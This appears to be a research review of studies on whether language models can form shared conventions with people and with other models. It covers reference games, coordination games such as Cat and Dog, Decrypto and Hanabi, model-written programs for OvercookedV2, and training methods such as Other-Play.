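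People and GPT-5 described the figures very differently. Jones and colleagues had a smaller model sort the descriptions into likenesses (such as "the ice skater"), geometry (such as the position of a triangle) and mixtures of the two. When two people played together, 68% of the descriptions were likenesses and 12% were geometry. When two copies of GPT-5 played together, 5% were likenesses, 38% were geometry and most of the rest were mixtures. When a person played with GPT-5, the person often proposed a short name that GPT-5 did not adopt.

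GPT-5 also failed to learn from success when it described figures to a person. How much of its wording it kept after a success did not differ significantly from how much it kept after a failure. When it described figures to a copy of itself, it kept more of the wording that had worked, as people did with either kind of partner.

In the first block, GPT-5 scored about the same with a copy of itself as with a person, at 56% and 54%. This suggests that its descriptions weren't especially suited to its own way of interpreting the figures, since a copy would then have understood them better from the start. The copies pulled ahead in the second block, when their score rose to 86%. A model can compare a new description with every word of an earlier one and with the result, so a director that repeats 56 words of geometry almost exactly makes the figure much easier for its copy to identify. A person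 can't hold ten such descriptions in memory and has to make sense of each one again.

### A prompt that fixed the length

Jones and colleagues then tested whether style alone caused the problem. They wrote a second prompt telling GPT-5 to describe things by what they resemble, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. In a new experiment with 142 participants, they compared this "Humanlike" prompt with the original prompt and with human partners.

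With the prompt, messages in the mixed games became about as short as those between two people, with a similar mix of likenesses and geometry. GPT-5 also began to reuse wording that had worked. Accuracy rose only slightly (p = 0.04) and remained far below that of human pairs. Successive descriptions also still overlapped less than they did in human pairs.

In the first experiment, 83% of GPT-5's partners thought it was an AI. With the new prompt, 59% thought it was human, which is no better than guessing, yet the pairs still did worse than two people. This weakens another explanation, that people stop trying once they suspect their partner is a machine.

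Pairs of GPT-5 copies with the Humanlike prompt were brief, consistent and very accurate. Jones and colleagues had developed the prompt in games between copies, adjusting it until the descriptions looked human. This resembles self-play training in Hanabi, except that they adjusted a prompt instead of a network's weights. The resulting style worked between copies and looked right to the experimenters, but the procedure didn't test whether a person would pick the right figure.

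### When the model gives the directions

Zeng and colleagues gave the partners a more natural conversation. Directors described 12 baskets in order, and matchers found each one among a larger set and put it in place. Both could send as many messages as they wanted, and they kept the same roles for four rounds. The model was GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off, so that it would answer quickly. Every combination of roles took part:

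| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Average change per round, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | lowest of the four | −1.1 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5.3 |

The third row is the most worrying for anyone who wants a model to guide people through a task. These pairs started slightly ahead of pairs of two people but lost 15 points per round, falling from 85% to about 40% by the fourth round.

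In the transcripts, GPT-5.2 failed in two ways. It kept adding new details to descriptions that had already worked, so the person could not rely on the old ones, and it sometimes described baskets in the wrong order or described the wrong basket. In one game, a person spent two rounds asking about the band below a basket's rim and found the right basket both times. In the third round, GPT-5.2 described a basket shaped like a cat's head instead. In the fourth, it described one that the person had already placed, and when the person pointed this out, it answered that this was correct.

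The second failure is a mistake about the task, not a disagreement about conventions, so the score for this condition mixes naming problems with task mistakes. Experimenters studying conventions should count the two separately.

When people gave the directions, the conversations used more words and turns than in any other condition. GPT-5.2 as matcher repeated descriptions back and asked for confirmation even when the basket was obvious. One person called a basket the front-facing rabbit with red eyes, and GPT-5.2 asked whether it had little feet, so the person mentioned the feet in later rounds. By the last round the person had dropped the red eyes, but GPT-5.2 brought them back, where a human matcher would more likely have replied "got it".

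Human pairs sometimes used their shared history in ways that GPT-5.2 did not. One pair settled on "scary rodent" for a basket, and the matcher supplied part of the name. Another director called a difficult basket "the one we worked hard on last time", a description that only the partner would understand.

### Telling a model to be brief, and telling it how

The model copies in Jones's study improved to 99%, while those in Zeng's study got worse. Members of both teams worked together to find out why. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) ran 40 basket games of five rounds each. Every game was between two copies of the same model, either GPT-5.2 or the newer GPT-5.5, with no human players.

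Half of the games used an implicit prompt, which contained the principle "Be concise but informative". The other half used an explicit prompt, which instructed the director to use just one or two words in later rounds. The explicit prompt also gave the model an imaginary reason to be brief, which was that the partner had to wait half a second for each character to send.

When given only the principle, GPT-5.2 pairs used about 1,250 words per round and GPT-5.5 pairs about 710, and neither figure fell much over the game. The explicit prompt cut these word counts by 63% and 76%, respectively. In the last round, the GPT-5.5 director described all 12 baskets in about 33 words, using labels such as "rect picnic" and "bunny red eye". All of those words came from the previous round's descriptions, and accuracy was 97.5%. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell as it used fewer words, reaching 92.5% in the last round.

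Zeng, Paige and colleagues conclude that the models can shorten their descriptions but don't work out from a general principle that they should. Human players in the January experiment had shortened theirs without being told to. The researchers acknowledge that the prompts they compared also differed in other ways. For example, the implicit prompt told the director to encourage confirmation and the matcher to explain which features it was using, so some of the extra words came from following the prompt. A fairer test would change only the sentence about length.

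The new games also give reason to doubt part of the January result. In January, GPT-5.2 could read the conversation from earlier rounds but could no longer see the accompanying pictures. In the new games, Zeng, Paige and colleagues kept the earlier pictures in view, marked which choices had been right, and warned the model that the order had changed. Accuracy was high in all conditions, even with GPT-5.2 and the implicit prompt.

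A model that can read "basket 3 is the one with the dark handle" but cannot see the old arrangement might easily apply the old order to the new round. That could explain many of the wrong-basket errors, including those that confused people. If so, the steep fall with human matchers was partly due to how the experimenters set up the model's memory. Zeng, Paige and colleagues did not repeat the games with people, so it is unclear how much of the fall would remain.

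### Who takes up whose words

A pair can also reach a common vocabulary because one partner does all the adapting. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) looked for this in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, with 40 people and GPT-4.1, an older model. A Helper, who could see a target pattern of four pieces, told a Worker how to build it from a set of 24. The four puzzles used the same four pieces in different arrangements. GPT-4.1 was the Worker in half of the sessions and the Helper in the other half. In half of the sessions, the Helper could also see the Worker's progress.

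The pairs solved more puzzles when the Helper could see the Worker's progress, but they did not get better with practice. Most of the phrases for the pieces came only from GPT-4.1. The number of phrases both partners used fell from puzzle to puzzle, although the decline was significant only when the Helper could see the Worker's progress. People said "the checkerboard" once it was clear which piece they meant, while GPT-4.1 kept saying "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern".

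Some people adopted GPT-4.1's habit of referring to pieces by identification number. The model had to include a piece's number in the command to move it, and it often mentioned the number in the chat, the only place people could see it. Some people then began to write instructions like "put ID0 on 0,0". This looks like a convention by Lewis's standard, since another name would have worked as well. The numbers were less convenient for the person than for the model, because the person had to remember them or ask for a list.

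Poelitz and colleagues suggest that people chose terms they thought the model would be sure to understand. This fits with research on conversations between people. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes an experiment in which a partner kept calling a doctor "the white coat". Speakers adopted the odd phrase more often when they believed the partner was a child rather than an adult. If people adapt more to partners they consider less able, they may adapt less to models as they come to see models as more able.

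*Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) measured style in a large collection of real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages. The models matched their users' style far more than people normally match each other, while the users adapted to the models about as much as they would to another person. The one-sided adaptation in the puzzle is therefore not a general rule about how models talk. However, a model can copy a person's casual tone and sentence patterns without adopting the name that person uses for an object.

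### From pairs to groups

If people adapt to a model's words, a group with many models might adopt the models' conventions. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, tested this in groups of 24 that mixed people with agents based on the open model Qwen2.5-VL. For 40 rounds, partners in random pairs each wrote a description of the same tangram, then saw the other's description and a score for how similar the two were.

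With three agents in the group, the final descriptions were 8% more alike than in a group of people only. They were 23% less alike when agents made up a third of the group, and 15% less alike when agents made up half. With 18 agents and six people, agreement was strong again, but the common vocabulary was mostly terms such as "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical", whereas in the group with three agents it had included "rabbit" and "sit".

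When agents made up at least a third of a group, people moved towards the agents' initial wording more than the agents moved towards theirs. When agents were in the majority, people also reported less agreement with the group's final description. The agents had this influence partly because they started out with similar wording and changed it less from round to round. When Chen and colleagues replaced them with a weaker, less consistent version of the same model in groups that were one third agents, the group's agreement recovered.

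This game rewarded similar wording, and nobody had to pick the tangram out from others. So it shows whose words spread through a group, but not whether those words would help anyone find the right picture. The results also come from a single tangram, and the group with the most agents contained only six people.

### Why mixed pairs fall behind

Talking and typing take people time and effort, but a long answer takes a model no such effort. This is a good explanation of why models don't shorten their descriptions unprompted, but it doesn't explain well why people misunderstand them, because when Jones and colleagues removed the difference in length, most of the difference in accuracy remained.

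Jones and colleagues suspect that partners need compatible ways of interpreting the figures before they can build a convention. Their second experiment supports this, since a short likeness such as "leaping dancer" works only if both partners see the dancer. A few extra games, in which Zeng and colleagues paired GPT-5.2 with models from other companies, also support it. With Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy fell to 50% by the last round whichever model was the director. With Claude Opus 4.5, it began at 25% or 33%. But these pairs played at most two games in each arrangement, and models from different companies may also have trouble with each other's message formats.

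The nearly equal scores in the first block of the tangram game count against a simple version of this explanation. Copies of GPT-5 did not understand each other's first descriptions much better than people did. They may still have learned faster because they interpreted the feedback in the same way. An experimenter could separate the two possibilities by giving every first-round description, by a person or a model, to both a human matcher and a model matcher. If people and models see the figures differently, each should do better with descriptions by its own kind.

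The prompt's wording clearly affects length and probably explains much of the two teams' disagreement about pairs of copies, but nobody has shown that it explains the gap with people. The Humanlike prompt is the only one in these studies designed to close that gap, and it closed only a small part of it. A prompt developed with human partners might do better.

Both main studies limited the model's reasoning, one to low effort and the other to none. Zeng and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 at low, medium and high effort in games between two copies of the model. These pairs were right 92% to 100% of the time in the last round, compared with 77% in the main experiment. Zeng and colleagues see no evidence of common ground because accuracy did not rise steadily. That is fair, but the results suggest that the decline in the main experiment came partly from switching reasoning off. With only one or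 two games per setting, and each basket worth 8 percentage points, the results can't show much more. The descriptions stayed long at every setting.

Of these explanations, the effort of speaking best accounts for the long descriptions, and limits on reasoning and memory best account for the falling accuracy in the basket game. Neither explains why people and GPT-5 still did poorly on tangrams even when descriptions were short and there were only ten figures. The most plausible cause is that they see the figures differently, though no one has tested this directly.

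### Which models the results cover

The experiments with people included GPT-4.1, GPT-5 at low reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 without reasoning, and two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. GPT-5.5 played only with its own copies. Five earlier models also played only with their own copies, in a tangram game studied by Zhao and Conwell (2025), whose work *TRACE* (2026) summarizes. Human pairs in that game improved from 78% to 96% over six rounds, while none of the model pairs formed conventions to a comparable extent.

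None of these studies paired a person with GPT-6 Astra or any other model from late 2026. Newer models may remember pictures better, interpret likenesses more as people do, or need less coaching to be brief. Games between copies of a newer model would not show whether it does better with people, because GPT-5 was right 99% of the time with its own copy and about 70% of the time with a person.

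## How language models do when partners cannot talk

When partners cannot talk, they may discover a misunderstanding only after they have lost points because of it. Language models released up to early 2026 often sent signals that a stranger could not interpret. By November 2026, newer models did much better by writing programs to play for them, but their partners in those tests were also programs.

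### A light with two meanings

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested models on small games that each isolate one difficulty. In Cat and Dog, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, on the other side of a wall, has to guess which. Alice makes one move. She can:

- turn on a light on Bob's side, or leave it off, for free;
- remove the wall, which costs 5 points and lets Bob see the animal;
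- end the game for 1 point.

Bob then either guesses or declines. A correct guess earns 10 points, a wrong guess loses 10, and declining earns half a point. Both players receive the same total.

Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5 points. Using the light is free, but it has no meaning of its own. Suppose that Alice turns it on for a cat, and that p is the probability that Bob reads it the same way. If he guesses, the signal is worth on average

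10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

which is more than 5 only if p is above 3/4. Between strangers nothing favours either code, so p is about 1/2 and the signal is worth nothing. A careful Bob would not even guess, because half a point is better than an even bet.

Hayler and colleagues told the models that they would be scored with independent partners, but most signalled anyway. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, reasoned that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other", then chose light to mean cat as the usual choice. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, saw that the light was on and, without considering declining, called the opposite code, light for dog, "the natural convention".

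When the researchers asked each model for Alice's move 100 times, some models did something worse than choosing an arbitrary code. Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on no matter which animal they saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the light. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always removed it.

These choices also depended on wording that should not have mattered, since the payoffs stayed the same. Changing the signal from "on or off" to "red or blue" made the GPT models remove the wall more often and the two small models remove it less often. Translating the game into German made Qwen3-14B more likely to end it at once for 1 point.

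Hayler and colleagues also told the models that their partner was an identical instance, to test whether a model that finds one code natural could at least use it with a copy of itself. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned the light on for both animals, so it acted as if it shared a code with its copy when it had none.

Models that wrote a program for both roles in advance, instead of choosing each move as it came, could also fail because they ordered the words differently. Many matched the words by order, but some put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", which pairs "cat" with "on". Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, which pairs "cat" with "off". In German, the alphabetical order of the animals reverses, since *Hund* comes before *Katze*. Programs by GPT-5.2 averaged 9.54 points with each other but −3.03 with programs by other models, so testing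 only separate runs of GPT-5.2 would have missed the problem.

### More reasoning and shared principles

Thinking for longer helped some models and not others. For three of the newer models, the share of games in which Alice removed the wall changed as follows:

| Model | Low reasoning effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

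With GPT-5 mini, more reasoning effort lowered the average score from 3.23 to 0.86. Hayler and colleagues found that smaller models given more room to reason were more likely to invent a convention and rely on it as if it were shared. Longer reasoning can show that a code is arbitrary, but it can also produce more reasons to expect the partner to choose the same code.

Short written instructions worked better. In strict zero-shot coordination, designers may agree on a learning rule before they know the game. By analogy, Hayler and colleagues let developers agree on a few general principles and put them in every model's instructions. Under these principles, a model should avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. A convention counts as arbitrary if another equivalent signal could replace it, or if the two players could swap roles. With these principles, every pair of models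 in the main comparison removed the wall and scored 5. Worked examples from three other games did not have this effect.

The test in the text resembles Lewis's condition that a different regularity would have worked as well, so it rules out conventions in general, including those that partners could build together. In a ten-round version of the game, players can learn what a signal means from earlier rounds, while revealing the answer every time earns 50 points. Without the principles, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points with its own copy and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7, but both scored exactly 50 with the principles.

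The principles could also cause a deadlock. In another game, two players have to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long. With the principles, Grok 4.1 Fast stopped destroying the bridge, but the two copies more often waited too long for each other to go first.

Hayler and colleagues also had a language model search for better principles by trial and error. It produced a set a third as long as their handwritten one, with an instruction to prefer actions that remain reasonable under several interpretations. The new principles improved Grok 4.1 Fast's results more than the handwritten ones did, but the researchers still list excessive caution as an open problem.

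### What stands out to a model

Partners can also look for a focal point instead of playing safe, but options can stand out in different ways. In one of Hayler and colleagues' games, one lever paid slightly more than the others and another carried a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5's programs chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro's reliably chose the one that paid more. Either rule would have let the two models coordinate if both had followed it.

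Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, compared more than 20 models with people who had answered the same questions in earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question offered a short list, such as five times of the week, and players scored if they chose the same item as an unseen partner. The researchers measured agreement by the chance that two randomly chosen players give the same answer, multiplied by the number of options. With five options, random choice gives 1 on average and unanimity gives 5. If eight of ten players choose Saturday night and two choose Sunday night, the index is

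5 × (8 × 7 + 2 × 1) ÷ (10 × 9) ≈ 3.2

On the Nottingham questions, people averaged 2.18, the Llama models 2.50 and the Qwen models 2.14. People did clearly better than the models when Aharon and colleagues pooled models from different families, so agreement within a family evidently comes partly from the models being related.

A high index shows only that the members of a group agree with one another. One question listed Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. Most people who were trying to match a partner chose Florida. The models tended to choose whichever option came first, although the order varied. When told to pick the option most unlike the others, they almost always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. Their index was then 2.86, compared with 2.88 for people, but a model that chose Ontario would have failed to match most of the people.

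A similar difference appeared with a list of years. When guessing what a partner would choose, people favoured 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number on the list. Both answers are unique in some way, so a player looking for a unique answer must still guess which kind of uniqueness a stranger will notice.

The open model GPT-oss-120B did no better when given more time to reason. It wrote longer justifications that often ended with the first option in the list. Telling models that they and their partner came from Nottingham helped a lot on one question, where nearly all of them then chose Saturday night, as people had. It did not help them settle on Florida in another. The basic instructions had said that the partner was another language model, so the new prompt changed the partner as well as mentioning a place. Some of the improvement may have come simply from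 asking the models to think about people.

### Word hints and an earlier generation in Hanabi

In the board game Decrypto, partners may exchange a few words but not explain them. Two teammates know four numbered keywords, for example star, jazz, thunder and plane. One, the encoder, receives a code such as 2-3-4 and gives a hint for each digit, such as "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". The other, the decoder, has to recover the code from the hints. An opponent who doesn't know the keywords also tries to recover it, using the hints and codes from earlier rounds. The team loses if the decoder gets the code wrong twice or the opponent gets it right twice.

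For *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (2025), Lupu, Willi and Foerster recorded ten games by pairs of people against a model opponent. They then replayed the human encoders' hints with a model as decoder. The human decoders had won 40% of the games. Claude 3.7, the best model, won about 17%, and the others won 7% or less.

Two simple programs that match words by how they occur in large collections of text show how private word associations can be. With the right settings, each played very well with a copy of itself, but both lost every game when people gave the hints, because they misinterpreted them. One program ranked "oil" as the fiftieth-closest hint to "fire", while the other did not rank it among the closest thousand.

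The evidence about people is thin because the ten games include only four human wins. The encoders were also recorded, so they could not give easier hints after a model's mistakes, and the models might have done better in live games. But Lupu and colleagues found a weakness that easier hints would not fix. When they asked models playing the encoder to predict the opponent's guess, most predicted a correct interception on nearly every turn, although the true rate was about 52%. They did so even in the first round, when the opponent has no evidence to guess from, so they apparently failed to set aside what only they and their teammate knew.

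*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, January 2026) tested 17 models on Hanabi, with each move chosen from a written description of the game. The best reasoning models averaged about 15 to 18 points out of 25, depending on the instructions and the number of players. Experienced people usually score higher, but the study included people only as a reference, not as partners. Teams that lost all their lives kept their points, so these scores would be lower under strict scoring.

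Pairs of different models usually scored between what the weaker and the stronger model scored with their own copies, whereas scores collapse when agents trained separately by self-play are paired. The models had probably read similar things about Hanabi, so their hints relied less on private conventions, and much of their trouble was weak play. But in a smaller version of Hanabi, Hayler and colleagues found that most failures came from mismatched assumptions about what hints meant. For example, the player receiving a hint assumed that every hinted card was meant to be played, while the partner had followed no such rule.

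These two studies tested models including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, all from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show what late-2026 models can do.

### Programs written for a stranger

Chirra and colleagues changed both the models and the way they played. They gave each model a description of the game, a place to write and run code, and two hours to write a program that would play well with programs from other, independent runs. The model never saw those other programs. It wrote a program, watched it play with a copy of itself, revised it and tried again. In the test games, the finished program played without the model's help.

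The model could measure only self-play, so it had to judge whether an improvement would carry over to play with a stranger. In some runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 wrote several alternative partners and tested its program with them.

The hardest kitchens in OvercookedV2 are the two where partners have to establish a signal during play. Each row below compares games with a program's or agent's own copy and games with partners from other runs of the same method:

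| Method | Simple kitchen: own copy | Simple kitchen: other runs | Wide kitchen: own copy | Wide kitchen: other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 145 | −81 | 194 | −30 |
| Fictitious Co-Play, the best earlier method here | 35 | 6 | 95 | 23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 127 | 33 | 195 | 195 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 172 | 168 | 209 | 120 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 180 | 155 | 214 | 202 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 161 | 155 | 214 | 177 |
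| Claude Fable 5.1 | 174 | 172 | 231 | 218 |

One of GPT-6 Astra's programs for the simple kitchen shows how partners could reach an understanding. When it plays the cook who knows the recipe, it places a marker on a counter and records which ingredient the partner then puts in the pot. It reuses the marker if the ingredient is right and tries another if the partner does nothing for long enough. When it plays the other cook, it treats a marker that changes after cooking has begun as a correction and reverses its reading. The same recipe can therefore end up with different signals for different partners.

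Other programs leave the work of establishing a convention to one partner. One written by Claude Fable 5.1 always signals by standing on the left or the right. The part of the program that interprets a partner's behaviour assigns probabilities to 17 possible meanings, including no meaning at all, and updates them after deliveries. Another program lets the partners divide the cooking differently. If the cook cannot read any signal, it leaves an empty plate on a shared counter, and the partner who knows the recipe can fill it with the right soup.

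These are rules for building a convention with a partner, and agents with a fixed code have no such rules. But the scores don't show how often the programs needed them. GPT-6 Astra's sender starts with a code that matches the layout of the counters, and programs from other runs may start with the same code. Pairing each program with a partner that uses the reverse code would show how well it adapts when its first guess is wrong.

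In the version of Yōkai, the game of grouping face-down cards, where players could still see the cards they had already looked at, the best earlier method averaged 4.8 points with partners from other runs. GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 7.3 and Claude Fable 5.1's averaged 7.0. In the ordinary game, where players must remember the cards, earlier agents scored almost nothing, while Astra's programs averaged 6.5 and Fable's averaged 6.9. Both scores exceed 5.7, a rough reference for people playing with each other. The programs averaged 8.0 in the 16-card version, where earlier agents had also failed.

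Programs written by different models also worked together. In every version of OvercookedV2 and Yōkai that Chirra and colleagues tested, mixed pairs scored higher than the best earlier method did when paired with partners from its other runs. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 generally made the best pair. In Cat and Dog, by contrast, programs that coordinated with others from the same model failed to coordinate with those from different models.

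### Following written conventions in Hanabi

For Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues also gave some runs the H-Group beginner text, including its worked examples. The resulting programs played with other runs of the same model, with human proxies and with the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows the conventions in the text. A lost game scored zero.

| Program's author | Instructions | Other runs | Human proxies | H-Group bot |
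|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Rules only | 18.74 | 15.53 | 7.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | With H-Group text | 18.26 | 16.92 | 18.54 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Rules only | 19.35 | 18.60 | 12.38 |
| Claude Opus 5 | With H-Group text | 19.09 | 17.75 | 18.21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Rules only | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | With H-Group text | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Rules only | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
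| Claude Fable 5.1 | With H-Group text | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |

The text raised all four models' scores with the bot. Claude Fable 5.1's programs went from 14.87 to 20.25 points, close to the 21.05 the bot scores with a copy of itself. Even without the text, Claude's programs did far better than Off-Belief Learning, which averages about 5 points with this bot.

The text made little difference with the human proxies, and the two Claude models scored slightly lower when they had it. Claude Fable 5.1's drop from 19.34 to 18.17 is small enough to be chance, but it could also be a real effect of following the rules too strictly. The proxies learned from people who combine beginners' signals with more advanced ones and don't follow either exactly, so a program that interprets every hint by the beginners' rules might misread some of theirs.

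The models also learned the finesse, a signal that points to one card but means another, which agents trained by Off-Belief Learning seldom use. In three-player games, GPT-6 Astra's programs started almost no finesses without the text. When given the text, they started one in 43% of the situations that allowed it, and the whole sequence succeeded in 32%, compared with 56.5% and 48% for the bot. Such situations arise in fewer than one turn in 200, so finesses add little to the average score, but their use is good evidence that the programs follow the text in detail.

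Weaker models had more trouble using the guide. It raised Claude Sonnet 5's score with the bot from 6.02 to 12.79 and GPT-5.5's from 7.13 to 10.05, but both models' programs then did worse when paired with programs from other runs of the same model. GPT-5.6 Luna's score with the bot did not improve, and its programs' average score with one another fell from 13.19 to 0.93. A model has to turn the guide into working code, and a partly working version of a complicated system can be worse than simple play.

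### Adding self-play to the program

The programs follow conventions well but play Hanabi worse than the best neural networks, which score above 24 with one another. Chirra and colleagues suspect this is because it is hard to write code that draws the right conclusions from a long history of moves. A neural network can learn to do this by practicing for billions of moves, but without guidance it learns private signals.

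Their hybrid method trains a network by self-play and uses a program as its guide to conventions. Training reduces

L_hybrid = L_self-play + λ × L_imitation

where L_self-play falls as the network's score rises. L_imitation is the average, over the positions the network reaches, of

−log(probability that the network gives to the program's move)

This term is about 0.11 if the network gives the program's move a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the probability is 0.1. Chirra and colleagues set λ to 0.2, so the term adds about 0.02 to the loss in the first case and 0.46 in the second. The network can still choose a different move from the program's if that move earns enough extra points.

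The human proxies come from a similar compromise between winning and imitation, but they imitate a set of recorded games. Unlike recorded games, a program can supply a move for any position, including the unusual ones that a half-trained network reaches.

| Method | Other runs | Human proxies | H-Group bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same self-play training without a program | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
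| Hybrid with GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |
| Hybrid with Claude Fable 5.1's program | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

The network scored less than half a point lower with partners of its own kind, but about ten points higher with the proxies and more than 17 points higher with the bot. It did better with the bot than the bot's own copy does. It also beat the programs it had learned from in all three columns, so practice improved its play without destroying the conventions.

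The hybrid clearly outperforms the best method that uses no conventions when the partner is the bot, but its lead may be small with the proxies, since Off-Belief Learning scored 21.04 in the first results of the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge.

### What the models already knew

The programs' success does not seem to come from memory, because models that knew more about OvercookedV2 did not consistently write better programs. When Chirra and colleagues questioned the models about OvercookedV2, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.10. Yet with partners from other runs, GPT-6 Astra's programs did better than Claude Fable 5.1's in three of the six kitchens.

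The two kitchens that the researchers designed are a stronger check. Ordinary self-play agents scored 90 and 80 there with copies of themselves, but 31 and 36 with agents from other runs. GPT-6 Astra's programs lost little when the partner changed, scoring 74 and 81 with copies of themselves and 66 and 77 with programs from other runs.

Memory is harder to rule out in Hanabi. All four models questioned could recall most of the beginners' conventions without seeing the text, so Claude Fable 5.1 already knew most of them when it scored 14.87 points with the bot without the guide. Its improvement to 20.25 with the guide therefore measures the value of having the text at hand, which is only part of the value of knowing the conventions. The researchers supplied only the published conventions, so the improvement also does not show that a model could learn an unfamiliar system from a page of instructions.

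### Why the later results are so much better

Better models account for much of the difference. Models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the older programs in Hayler and colleagues' study in a single attempt. When Chirra and colleagues also gave GPT-6 Astra one attempt and did not let it run code, its programs still beat the best earlier trained agents in nine of ten game settings.

Revising a program after test games improved its cross-play score over the model's first submission in all 30 comparisons, across three models and ten settings. Access to coding tools without those test games usually did not help. Revising also could not make up for a weak model. In the simple kitchen where partners must establish a signal, revision raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 69 for a single attempt to 155, but GPT-5.6 Luna's programs reached only 8 after revision.

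The instructions also mattered. When Chirra and colleagues asked instead for the highest possible self-play score, the more capable models had a larger gap between self-play and cross-play, because they were better at inventing private signals that raised that score. Greater ability thus helps a model prepare for a stranger only if it is instructed to. A difference in instructions does not explain the older failures, because Hayler and colleagues also told their models to prepare for strangers.

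The games differ in ways that probably matter. Cat and Dog lasts one round, so nobody can learn from a mistake, while players in OvercookedV2 can tell from a delivery whether they understood each other. But feedback was not enough for the older models. In the ten-round version of Cat and Dog, the programs they wrote averaged about 25 points when paired with programs by other models, half of what they would have earned by revealing the answer every time.

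GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both studies and did well in only one. In Cat and Dog it removed the wall in at most 11% of games. Some OvercookedV2 kitchens offer a similar safe choice, a button that shows both cooks the recipe, and there its programs scored 129 and 133 with partners from other runs. The stakes may explain part of this. A correct delivery earns 20 points, a wrong one loses 20, and the button costs 5. Ignoring the time it takes, relying on a private code for a single delivery pays only if

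20p − 20(1 − p) > 15

so p has to be above 7/8, compared with 3/4 in Cat and Dog. The button is also cheap next to the prize, while removing the wall costs half of it, and Hayler and colleagues noticed that models were strongly averse to paying that penalty. Neither study tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 on Cat and Dog, so it remains possible that the newest models would still trust an arbitrary light.

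### Bots and proxies are not people

In OvercookedV2 and Yōkai, these programs were partnered only with other programs written by a language model. The Hanabi tests come closer to measuring play with people, but their proxies represent only players from one online community. Results with proxies can also be wrong about which agent will do best with people, as they were in Overcooked. Chirra and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of safe or effective coordination with humans in real-world settings.

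The programs also rely on signals and responses coming at a pace that suits other programs. One of Claude Fable 5.1's senders changes its pattern of markers if the pot stays empty for 20 steps, treating this as a sign that the cook cannot read the pattern. A person still working out what the markers meant would see them change.

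## Training agents without arbitrary private signals

Researchers can instruct a language model to prepare for strangers, but an agent that learns a game from scratch learns only from its score. They therefore have to change the training so that private codes no longer raise the score. They have tried relabelling the game, controlling how agents interpret past moves, making agents act more randomly, and showing each agent what its partner is attending to.

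### Other-Play and the solved lever game

Self-play rewards an agent for breaking ties the same way as its copy. Other-Play, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020 along with the lever game, removes that advantage by relabelling the game for the partner using symmetries, which are relabellings that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping two colours in Hanabi is a symmetry because the rules treat all colours alike, but swapping two numbers is not, because cards must be played in numerical order.

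Where self-play maximizes the average total reward J(π₁, π₂), Other-Play maximizes

the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ

where φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after relabelling. In the lever game, the symmetries are all the ways of rearranging the nine levers that pay 1. The tenth lever never moves, because no other lever pays 0.9. Compare three policies:

- Always pull one particular lever that pays 1. After relabelling, the partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine, so the average is 1/9 × 1 ≈ 0.11.
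- Pull the 0.9 lever half the time and that other lever half the time. The average is (1/4 × 0.9) + (1/4 × 1/9) ≈ 0.25.
- Always pull the 0.9 lever. The partner always does the same, so the average is 0.9.

Over 30 random starts, Other-Play agents settled on the 0.9 lever and coordinated just as well with partners from other runs.

At the start of each training game, the program randomly relabels the colours for each player, so one may see a red card where the other sees a green one. A code such as "red means discard" cannot form, because the same hint reaches the partner as a different colour from game to game. The learning algorithm stays the same, and the relabelling adds little computation to training.

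In Hanabi, agents trained with one method scored an average of 2.52 with partners from other training runs. Relabelling raised this to 15.32, training the agents to predict which of their own cards were playable raised it to 17.65, and doing both raised it to 22.07. Hu and colleagues think the prediction task encourages agents to act on the literal content of hints.

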